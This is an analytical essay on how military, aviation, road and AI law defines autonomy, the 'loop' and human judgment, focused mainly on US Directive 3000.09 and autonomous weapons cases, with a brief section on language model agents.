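# Who counts as deciding: definitions of autonomy and human judgment in military, aviation, road and AI law

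## Deciding, approving and supervising: the basic distinctions

Many areas of law attach consequences to decisions, such as ordering an attack, driving through a red light, landing an aircraft or refusing a loan. Courts and regulators look for the person responsible, but machines now do part of the work, sometimes nearly all of it. Lawmakers and officials have responded with concepts such as the autonomous weapon, the driver, the pilot in command, human oversight and the solely automated decision. These help settle who made a decision when a person and a machine produced the result together. The concepts developed separately, in defence ministries, transport agencies and data-protection law, and are not always consistent.

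In a hypothetical case, software connected to a camera at a guard post detects an object in the sky, classifies it as a hostile drone and recommends shooting it down. A soldier reads the recommendation and presses "approve". A gun shoots down the object, which turns out to be a surveyor's drone. It is difficult to say who decided to shoot.

On the plainest reading, the soldier decided to fire, since the gun would not have fired without the press. But if the screen showed only a red box and the word "hostile", the soldier had nothing to weigh against the classification, and one could fairly hold that the software decided. Months earlier, an engineer had chosen how confident the software must be before it labels an object hostile, which affected how many harmless drones would be given that label. A commander had put the gun there and written the orders for its use. Any of the four could plausibly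 be said to have decided. The soldier's record does not help much, because a log of 400 approvals out of 400 fits both a soldier who never looks and one who checks every time and finds the software right.

The decision point is the step after which the outcome is fixed unless someone intervenes. If the gun fires only when the soldier presses "approve", the decision point is the press. If the software is changed so that the gun fires after ten seconds unless the soldier presses "cancel", the decision point moves back to the software's recommendation, even though the soldier has the same screen and the same information. If the soldier looks away for ten seconds, the gun fires under the second design but not the first.

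### Automation and autonomy

Automation is the simpler of the two words. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines it in its human factors standard *Automation* (2003) as a device or system independently performing a function that a person used to perform. Autopilots and thermostats both fit this definition.

Autonomy is harder to define, partly because official usage has not kept it separate from automation. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2012 that a system has autonomy when it can perform some action automatically or, within set limits, in a "self-governing" way. Bornstein (2015) repeated this definition for an industry audience in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* explained that the Board meant only the automation of a particular function within programmed limits.

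Other writers define autonomy by how little a person is involved. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, treats it as a machine's ability to operate without human supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an AI agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as a choice separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching.

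This second usage is more helpful for law because it separates two things that can vary independently. Automation is the transfer of a function from a person to a machine, and autonomy is how far the machine then performs that function without a person. The guard post is highly automated in both versions, but replacing the approve button with a countdown makes it more autonomous without changing the code that recognises drones.

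### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for a person's role in relation to a machine come from control engineering, where a loop is a cycle of sensing and correcting. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. *Losing Humanity* gives the now standard three-part version for weapons. A human is in the loop if the weapon can deliver force only on a human command, on the loop if an operator oversees the weapon and can override it, and out of the loop if the weapon selects targets and delivers force without any human input. Outside weapons, "in the loop" means that a person must approve each action, "on the loop" that a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" that no person does either during the action.

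The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these terms to the categories in US weapons policy: "in the loop" to semi-autonomous, "on the loop" to human-supervised autonomous, and "out of the loop" to autonomous. But as Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) noted, the US term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons under human supervision, so it is not a synonym for "out of the loop".

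A more serious problem is that someone has to choose where the loop begins and ends. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), an essay in the magazine *Providence*, uses the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop covers the whole attack, but not if it covers only the interception. DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly with a crewed fighter. A former Air Force secretary compared the human pilot's part to calling plays. It is unclear whether someone in that role is in the loop, though a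 former NATO secretary general has classed a person who gives only the initial order as outside it.

The vocabulary also sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. The US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, comes close to the guard post. An operator certifies the target, usually within a very short window. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said that the human "just presses the button that gives the authorization to the weapon". This operator is formally in the loop, and DiNapoli complains that the same is true of a person who is asleep at the switch or who suffers from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Losing Humanity* stipulates that an on-the-loop weapon counts as fully autonomous where supervision is very limited.

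People also put humans in the loop for different reasons. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, on whom DiNapoli draws, counted nine roles, which include correcting errors, slowing the process down, protecting the dignity of those the decision affects, carrying liability and preserving jobs. A person who is there to catch mistakes needs very different powers from one who is there to take the blame, even if both have the same position relative to the loop.

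DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should stop using the vocabulary. That seems to go further than the examples require. An inspector could check the statement "a human is in the loop for the decision to fire" or "the operator has four seconds and sees only the track", but not the phrase "in the loop" on its own. American officials have often used the phrase to reassure audiences that policy always keeps a human in the loop, but the Providence essay points out that US policy contains no such general promise. A 2022 policy review did make that promise for nuclear weapons.

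### Levels and stages

Engineers had tried to be more exact long before the debate over weapons. Sheridan and Verplank's study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), introduced a ten-level scale of automation. In the version later writers usually print, the person does everything at level 1, and the computer decides everything and ignores the person at level 10. At level 5, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. The guard post with its approve button is at level 5 and the version with a countdown is at level 6, so the scale reflects the shift in the decision point.

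The older scale records little about what happened before that point. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can have a different level for each. A full description therefore has four values, and the guard post and the AMRAAM show how much the older scale's single value leaves out.

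| Stage | Guard post with approve button | AMRAAM missile |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Camera and software detect the object | Pilot finds the aircraft on radar |
| Analysing it | Software classifies the object as hostile | Pilot determines that the aircraft is hostile |
| Selecting a decision | Software recommends firing, soldier approves | Pilot chooses to fire |
| Acting | Gun fires | Missile finds the target again and intercepts it |

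Both weapons have a human in the loop, since neither uses force without a human command. But the pilot handed over mainly the last stage, while the soldier kept little more than a veto. If the target proves to be civilian, the pilot can explain why it looked hostile, whereas the soldier can report only that the screen labelled it hostile.

The four stages show where the work was done, but a lawyer still has to choose which stage to call the decision. The boundary between analysis and selection is particularly unclear. If the standing order is to shoot down hostile drones, there is little left to select once a machine labels a drone "hostile", so a machine that formally only analyses comes close to choosing the target.

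Single scales have survived, probably because regulators and managers find one number easier to use than four. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces a line from Sheridan and Verplank's scale through the levels of driving automation to the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed for agents. Those five are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Like earlier single scales, they do not show which steps the user gets to see. For example, the user is an "approver" both when an agent asks permission before every payment and when it asks only before deleting files.

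### What a definition of autonomy is for

People disagree over definitions partly because they want them for different purposes. A definition can trigger a set of rules, set a design requirement, or assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

US weapons policy keeps the three fairly distinct. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that needs no more input from an operator after activation to select and engage targets. The definition serves mainly to trigger a review, since a weapon that meets it will generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An official should be able to apply such a definition to a design on paper. It helps that, as the Congressional Research Service observes, this one is based on the operator's role rather than the weapon's technical sophistication.

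The definition gives an engineer almost no guidance on what to build. That guidance comes from a separate standard in the same policy, which requires the design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The policy also has more specific requirements, such as an interface that trained operators can readily understand. A standard based on human judgment has to allow for degrees and circumstances. It would therefore be a poor test of whether the rules apply, because two officials could disagree about the same weapon.

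Neither provision identifies who is responsible for a bad result. Human Rights Watch considered holding the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself responsible for the actions of a fully autonomous weapon, and found every option unsatisfactory. The definition could not have helped to choose among them, because it describes what a machine can do. US policy has a separate rule that the people who authorise or use the weapon remain responsible for compliance with the law of war.

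A rule that is good for identifying a responsible person can be a bad guide to design. In August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. Navy investigators blamed the crew, DiNapoli recounts, and the Navy later charged the captain with homicide. The crew were steering, so it was clear who was in control. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, another station on the bridge could take over the steering unilaterally, and control passed to one by accident. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the crew's position a "moral crumple zone", the part of the system that absorbs the blame. According to press reporting that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or deploying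 the system faced known consequences.

### Four questions

The rules for weapons, cars, aircraft and AI systems use different words, but all of them have to settle the same matters, openly or by implication:

1. **Which step counts as the decision?** At the guard post it could be the classification, the approval or the earlier order to deploy the gun.
2. **Who is treated as taking it?** The answer can depart from the facts. A law may treat someone as the decision-maker because of an office they hold, even if a machine did the choosing.
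3. **What must that person know and be able to do?** The soldier may need the camera image, enough time, training, and a real option to refuse.
4. **Who answers for the result?** This may be the person from the second question, or an employer, a commander or a manufacturer.

A body of rules can be precise about one aspect of a decision and barely address another. The US definition of an autonomous weapon, for instance, is fairly exact about which step the machine performs but leaves the operator's knowledge to other provisions.

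### Language model agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A language model agent is a language model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It chooses its own steps toward the goal, using the result of each to choose the next, until it finishes or stops to ask a person.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the field has no standard definition of an agent and compares those of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use and keep control over how they accomplish a task. Anthropic's definition bears more directly on who decided because it stresses control of the steps, whereas OpenAI's stresses delegation.

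The guard post has one recommendation and one button, but an agent repairing a company's billing software may read files, rewrite code, run tests and change a live database, and any of these steps may have its own decision point. Its user may have approved a plan at the start, a few steps along the way, or only the original request. Users do not always know which arrangement applies. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it an instruction at all because they could not tell how much it would do.

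## Autonomous weapon: selecting and engaging targets

In November 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. The policy is usually called Directive 3000.09. People well outside the Pentagon now borrow from the glossary in the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive.

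The directive does not ban any weapon. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, describes a decade of confusion on this point, in which campaigners mistook the 2012 text for a moratorium and some department officials treated it as a de facto barrier to autonomous systems. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

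### Who picks the target

The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it can "select and engage targets" with no further input from an operator, meaning a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The glossary has no entry for "activated" or "engage". It does define target selection, the term on which most hard cases depend, as identifying a single target, or a specific group of them, "for engagement".

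A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. As long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets, the system may find, track and identify potential ones, alert the operator to them, rank those the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target at the end of its flight.

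The AMRAAM missile is therefore semi-autonomous, although it guides itself to the aircraft. For missiles like this, which lock on to a target only after launch, the glossary says crews must rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the only targets the seeker can pick up when it switches on are ones an operator has selected. Because the requirement concerns probability, a missile does not become autonomous by locking on to the wrong aircraft. But if a pilot fired the same missile into empty sky in case something hostile turned up, the missile would be selecting the target because no operator had done so.

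The gun at the guard post is semi-autonomous if it has an approve button, because the software points out a potential target and the soldier selects it. If it has a countdown instead, it is autonomous, because it can fire without further input. The cancel button does not change that, since the definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The button may put the gun in a subcategory, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, but only if it lets the soldier stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a soldier typically needs fifteen seconds to recognise a surveyor's drone, a ten-second countdown arguably fails that condition.

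The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target, which can seem counterintuitive. A missile that nobody can call back may be semi-autonomous, because the pilot has already chosen its target by launch. A gun supervised by a soldier with a cancel button is autonomous, because the soldier may never make a choice. Under the same definition, a C-RAM operator who merely presses the button has selected the target. A separate standard covers the quality of that person's judgment.

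The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined target selection as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged". A small change of wording in 2023 made it the "identification" of a target for engagement, which is harder to distinguish from what a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself. Such a weapon may identify potential targets, so the line between this permitted function and the reserved one of selecting targets now depends on the words "potential" and "for engagement". At a guard post with a standing order to shoot down hostile drones, labeling a drone "hostile" could count as either function. The older word was probably better, since a determination is more clearly a choice.

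### Capability and intention

A weapon is defined as autonomous by what it can do and as semi-autonomous by what someone intends it to do, so one weapon can meet both definitions. For example, a drone would meet both if its software could search an area and attack what it finds, but the army that bought it intended it to attack only targets that its crews had marked by hand.

The rules on senior review resolve this overlap according to how the weapon is intended to function. A semi-autonomous weapon needs no such review if none of its modes is intended to function as an autonomous weapon. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes does need review, unless another exemption applies. Before formal development and again before fielding, officials must document any claim that a weapon is exempt. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes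 it outside the exemption.

Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) describes two drones made by the American arms company Anduril, the Altius 600 and 700, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has found a potential target, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous. A change of settings or standing orders could move the same hardware from one category to the other.

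A test of intention makes sense because a pure capability test would cover weapons that nobody plans to use autonomously, and a software update could suddenly change a weapon's category. But under a test of intention, an inspector cannot classify a weapon just by examining it, and also has to look at training manuals, orders and procurement files. The directive also does not specify whose intention counts, and the manufacturer, the service that buys the weapon and the commander who uses it may have different intentions.

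The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. This addressed one obvious way a semi-autonomous weapon could start acting as an autonomous one. The 2023 version drops this rule but has a more general one, that a weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, or else stop or get further input. The definition of an autonomous weapon still covers a drone that is meant to pick a new target after losing its link, but engineers are no longer expressly required to prevent this behaviour.

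### Groups and types

The directive allows an operator to select either individual targets or a "specific target group". The 2012 version used this term without defining it. The 2023 glossary defines it as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as one flight of enemy aircraft, one formation of tanks or one flotilla of ships. The definition excludes whole classes and types of target, for example all tanks of one model.

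Without this exclusion, the two categories would be almost indistinguishable. A commander could send drones over a whole province with orders to destroy every tank of a certain model, and the drones would count as semi-autonomous because a person had chosen the model. Under the glossary they are autonomous, because the commander has chosen only the model and the drones select the particular tanks when they find them.

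Tan is partly right that the limits of a specific target group are unclear. The glossary does not limit how many targets a group may contain, how far apart they may be or how long a selection remains valid. But it explicitly rules out classes and types of target, whereas Tan only infers from the repeated word "particular" that a description such as "any armored vehicle" could be too broad for a semi-autonomous weapon.

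In Tan's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against one formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now search for them individually, even if it stays within the area the brigade assigned to it.

Suppose the formation had ten tanks, and four more of the same model, from another unit, are hiding in the same woods. If the commander selected the formation's ten tanks, wherever they might go, a drone that finds one of them is doing what the AMRAAM does when it finds its target aircraft again. The comparison holds only if the drone can tell the ten from the four. Software that recognises the model but not the individual tank would attack any of the fourteen, so in practice it would be searching for a type of tank.

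If the commander selected a formation, that target no longer exists. The word "discrete" and the glossary's examples, which are all units that move together, suggest this reading. The software then selects a new target each time it picks out a tank, so a weapon that officials had accepted as semi-autonomous is acting as an autonomous one. Tan thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgment. If the swarm then violated the law of war, it would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike was responsible.

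The general rule on time and area is of some practical help here, though Tan does not apply it to the example. A commander who meant to hit a column on a road has not obviously meant to chase single tanks through woods, so the swarm should break off or request confirmation. The question then becomes what the commander intended, which the commander could settle in advance with a broad order such as "these tanks, anywhere within five kilometres, for the next two hours". The broader the order, the more likely other tanks are to fit it too, and the less the original selection distinguishes the ten from the rest.

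A strike can hit something the operator did not select without being an unintended engagement. The glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets" of American operations. Nobody selected the other four tanks for this strike, but they belong to the enemy and the commander may be happy to see one destroyed, so it is unclear whether destroying one would count as unintended.

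### Harpy, Kargu-2 and Operation Spiderweb

The Israeli Harpy is a drone from the early 1990s that can detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters. Tan calls it arguably an autonomous weapon under the US definition. For the Harpy's most natural use, the case is stronger than "arguably", because the definition does not count a type of target as a specific group. "Enemy radars" is a type, so a crew that launches a Harpy to attack whatever radar it detects has not selected a specific group. The same drone could be semi-autonomous if the crew aimed it at one known radar and had good reason to think that it would detect no other. The Harpy also shows that a weapon can be autonomous in this sense without modern AI. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quotes an official as saying that not all future weapons of this kind will use AI.

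The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is harder to classify because the facts are disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using it against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes in full.

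The missing data connection shows that nobody could supervise the drone at that moment, but the US definition depends on who selected the target. Under that definition, the drone was autonomous if it flew off with no target and then picked out a convoy, but not if an operator had marked a truck before the connection ended and the drone only finished the attack. The account in Just Security does not establish which happened. STM's statement is relevant to a test of intention, but a manufacturer's account of how customers should use a drone is weak evidence of how Libyan forces used it.

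Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is a better documented case of a person selecting the targets and a machine doing most of the rest. Ukraine used quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Tan reports that operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while the drones had enough onboard AI to adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. This still looks semi-autonomous, since under the glossary a semi-autonomous weapon may rank targets within a group that an operator has selected. Aircraft parked at a particular airfield are a clearly discrete group, and they are unlikely to scatter before a small drone reaches them. The attack would not count as semi-autonomous if the operators had only loaded images of a bomber and let the drones look for one.

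The clearest recent candidate for an autonomous weapon is Russia's V2U, which Tan says can reportedly find, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. Accounts differ somewhat. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia has come closest.

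### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval in addition to the ordinary procurement process. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again before fielding, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

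In the first round, the officials check the design and the plans, verifying among other things that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. In the second round, they look for evidence that the weapon, its interface and its crews' training work under realistic conditions, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Formal development starts fairly late, after the preliminary design review in smaller programmes, so engineers may have settled a good deal of the design before the first round. The directive counts the operational use of a prototype as fielding, so prototypes used operationally also require the second round.

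An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change enough that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Kahn stresses that the 2023 text also applies to weapons that gain autonomous functions through an upgrade, even after years in service.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
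- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that select only materiel targets, meaning equipment as opposed to people;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel targets;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, to materiel targets.

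The second exemption probably covers the guard post with a countdown, if the post protects a base with people in it and the soldier can stop the gun in time. The gun meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the officials who review such weapons would not have to review it. It would still need ordinary testing and legal review. Human Rights Watch understandably but mistakenly describes this as an exemption for semi-autonomous systems. These weapons select their own targets, and the department exempts them because of what they attack, in what circumstances and under whose supervision.

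The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service notes that a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Another law requires annual reports to the defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The public knows very little about how the review works. Human Rights Watch cites a Defense Department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes another spokesperson, who declined to discuss the process for "any particular weapon system". When a court interprets a statute, its reading becomes public and shapes later cases, but outsiders have no such rulings to consult for this review and can only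 guess how officials would treat a scattered formation.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (by laser or wire, for example), mines or unexploded ordnance. It also does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, an exclusion that the 2012 version did not state explicitly. None of these exclusions depends on who makes the decision. A mine, once laid, goes off without further action by an operator, so it comes close to meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon.

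The exclusions can also combine in a single attack. Suppose an unarmed drone finds and identifies a tank, software chooses it from a list of possible targets, and a gun crew fires an unguided shell at its coordinates. The drone is unarmed and the shell is unguided, so neither is covered. The software might be covered if officials regarded it as part of a weapon system, but the department could also treat it as a planning tool. The crew fired the gun, but they may have known nothing about the target except its location.

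The CSIS paper argues that this gap is becoming more important than the status of individual drones, because software that assigns targets to many weapons may do more of the selecting than any single weapon. The same question arises for language models used outside the weapon. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention, including one "running as the software that commands" a munition. This is consistent with the existing definition, which already depends on function. But the paper also includes any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which seems too broad. That could cover a program that sorts intelligence reports, and officials would learn little about who chose a target by reviewing every such program.

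### What changed from 2012

The rewrite lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24, by Breaking Defense's count, and added a flow chart, ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise on reviews. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". Kahn and Human Rights Watch disagree about the policy's merits, but both accept that its substance stayed much the same.

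That is a fair description of the policy as a whole, but it fits the parts that identify a decision less well. The new definition of a specific target group closed a large potential loophole, while the looser definition of target selection and the missing rule on lost communications have the opposite effect. The department also added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and allowed weapons that defend a base to be located elsewhere and operate through a network. The 2012 waiver for urgent cases could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such limit, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to arrange a legal review of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify.

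The change to "unintended engagement" is harder to judge. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended persons or objects, and the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that the new wording leaves out harm to things nobody aimed at, such as civilian infrastructure near a target. A defence official told campaigners that the aim was to broaden the term. Both have a point. A missile that attacks the wrong vehicle and misses now counts, whereas the 2012 definition required damage. Incidental harm now counts only as "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", but the old definition also included those words, so the loss is probably smaller than Human Rights Watch fears.

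The department also added a caution to its definition of failure. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, and does not mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch objects that weapons should never engage targets if they operate without meaningful human control or target people.

### Other places to draw the line

The Congressional Research Service notes that governments have no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Some competing proposals would use a different test from the Pentagon's and can classify the same weapon differently. The guard post is a useful test case if we add that its software can fire the gun by itself, but that the army has disabled this function in the version with an approve button and has no plans to use it.

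| Test | Approve button | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: who selects, and what mode of use someone intends | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if the soldier can stop it in time |
| *Losing Humanity*: what the person can do, and how closely they supervise | Human in the loop | Human on the loop, or fully autonomous if supervision is very limited |
| CSIS proposal: what the agent is capable of | Arguably autonomous | Autonomous |
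| Treaty proposed by Human Rights Watch and IHRC: whether human control is meaningful, and whether the weapon targets people | Depends on what the soldier sees and can do | Depends on what the soldier sees and can do |

The CSIS row is the least certain because the paper does not discuss disabled functions. If "capable" includes what the software could do after a change of settings, the approve button does not affect the weapon's category, and many weapons that people now operate by hand might count as autonomous.

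The proposed treaty would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. The second ban does not affect the gun, because it shoots at drones. Whether the treaty would ban or regulate the gun therefore depends on how much control the soldier has. It could treat both versions of the guard post the same way, or even ban the one with the approve button and only regulate the one with the cancel button. A soldier with a clear camera image and ten seconds to press "cancel" may have more control than one who has an approve button but sees only a red box and the word "hostile". Under the Pentagon's definition, only the gun with the approve button would be semi-autonomous.

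## Human judgment and human control over the use of force

The American categories classify weapons by who selects the target, but they set no standard for how well a person has to choose. A soldier who presses "approve" after seeing only a red box has selected the target just as much as one who studied a clear image. Two rival standards address this. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while campaigners, many scholars and many governments want "meaningful human control". The two overlap a good deal in practice. The main disagreement is over whether a person can exercise enough judgment before launch, without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit.

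### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon's design "allow" its commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Department of Defense did not define that phrase, although the directive's glossary defines lesser terms such as "operating state". The standard applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so a weapon does not meet it just because a person fires it.

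The vagueness is deliberate. American diplomats defended the phrase as flexible at United Nations talks in 2016, and in an August 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government rejected any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". It argued that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This is reasonable up to a point. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, whereas planners may spend weeks on a strike against a building in a city. A rule that required the same involvement in both cases would either demand too little of the planners or leave the crew too little time to stop the missile.

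The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgment over the use of force means broader involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. On this reading, a person can exercise judgment over an attack without operating the weapon after launch.

The main rule requires only that a weapon's design "allow" human judgment, so a weapon with an excellent interface satisfies it even if the crew never look at the screen. Other provisions partly fill this gap. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and in line with the law of war. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, require personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care".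 None of these provisions defines what "appropriate" requires of a particular soldier in a particular situation.

People exercise much of this judgment long before an attack. Engineers decide what the software will treat as a target and when it should break off. Testers try the weapon against an enemy who adapts and look for unexpected behaviour. The armed services write doctrine and training materials that explain the limits of the weapon's autonomy. A commander then decides to use the weapon in a particular place for a particular length of time. After launch, a person may or may not be able to stop it.

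Early judgment has advantages. An engineer who tests a weapon for a year can learn more about its errors than a soldier can in four seconds. Another US paper from 2018 argued that automated identification and selection of targets can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". If that is true of a given weapon, requiring a hurried last-minute approval could make its attacks worse. But the engineer can plan only for kinds of situation, not for the particular street where the weapon will be used. The commander knows that street but may have only a rough idea of how the software classifies what its sensors detect there. Each can therefore exercise appropriate judgment over part of the attack without anyone having judged the whole.

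It is also hard to show that anyone has violated the standard. Courts give other undefined legal standards, such as "reasonable care" in negligence, their content by deciding cases in public, but officials apply this one in private. Its wording does not rule out a weapon that nobody supervises, and in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz rejected as a myth the idea that American policy requires a human in the loop. Pentagon statements have nonetheless helped the idea persist. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department maintains in the directive that an operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities, but the 2023 text contains no such rule.

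### Deciding before the target is known

Suppose a commander sends a munition to attack any enemy tank it finds in a certain valley during the next hour. The weapon is autonomous under the US definition, since its software selects the tank. Defenders of such attacks would still say that the commander decided to destroy the tank, because the commander knew what kind of target the munition would attack and set the place, the time and the military purpose. Not knowing which tank seems no worse than not knowing which soldier an artillery barrage will hit. Commanders have long delegated in this way, for example by ordering a submarine captain to sink enemy warships in a strait.

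The law of war gives this argument some support. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, places its main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that the law binds people and does not require weapons to make legal determinations. If so, the commander must be able to judge whether the whole operation is lawful before ordering it, and the tank-hunting software does not have to judge whether a strike is lawful.

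The objection is that nobody judged this particular tank, because the commander judged only a class of targets. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross stressed that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. By the time the munition finds a tank, the crew may have climbed out to surrender, or a column of refugees may be passing it. The law protects people who surrender, and prohibits attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The commander could not have weighed either development at launch because neither had happened yet.

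The comparisons with older methods do not fully answer this. A submarine captain can notice that a warship has struck its colours. A shell cannot, but it goes where the gunner aimed it, and the commander can study that place beforehand. The munition goes to whatever matches a description, anywhere in the valley.

On the other hand, no one who orders an attack knows everything about the moment of impact. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft on radar cannot be sure what will have happened by the time it arrives. How troubling this is depends on how likely something important is to change between the decision and the strike, and on whether the weapon would react if it did. Little is likely to change in one square kilometre of empty desert over ten minutes, but so much can change across a province over two days that a commander whose order covers it has barely decided anything about the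 individual strikes.

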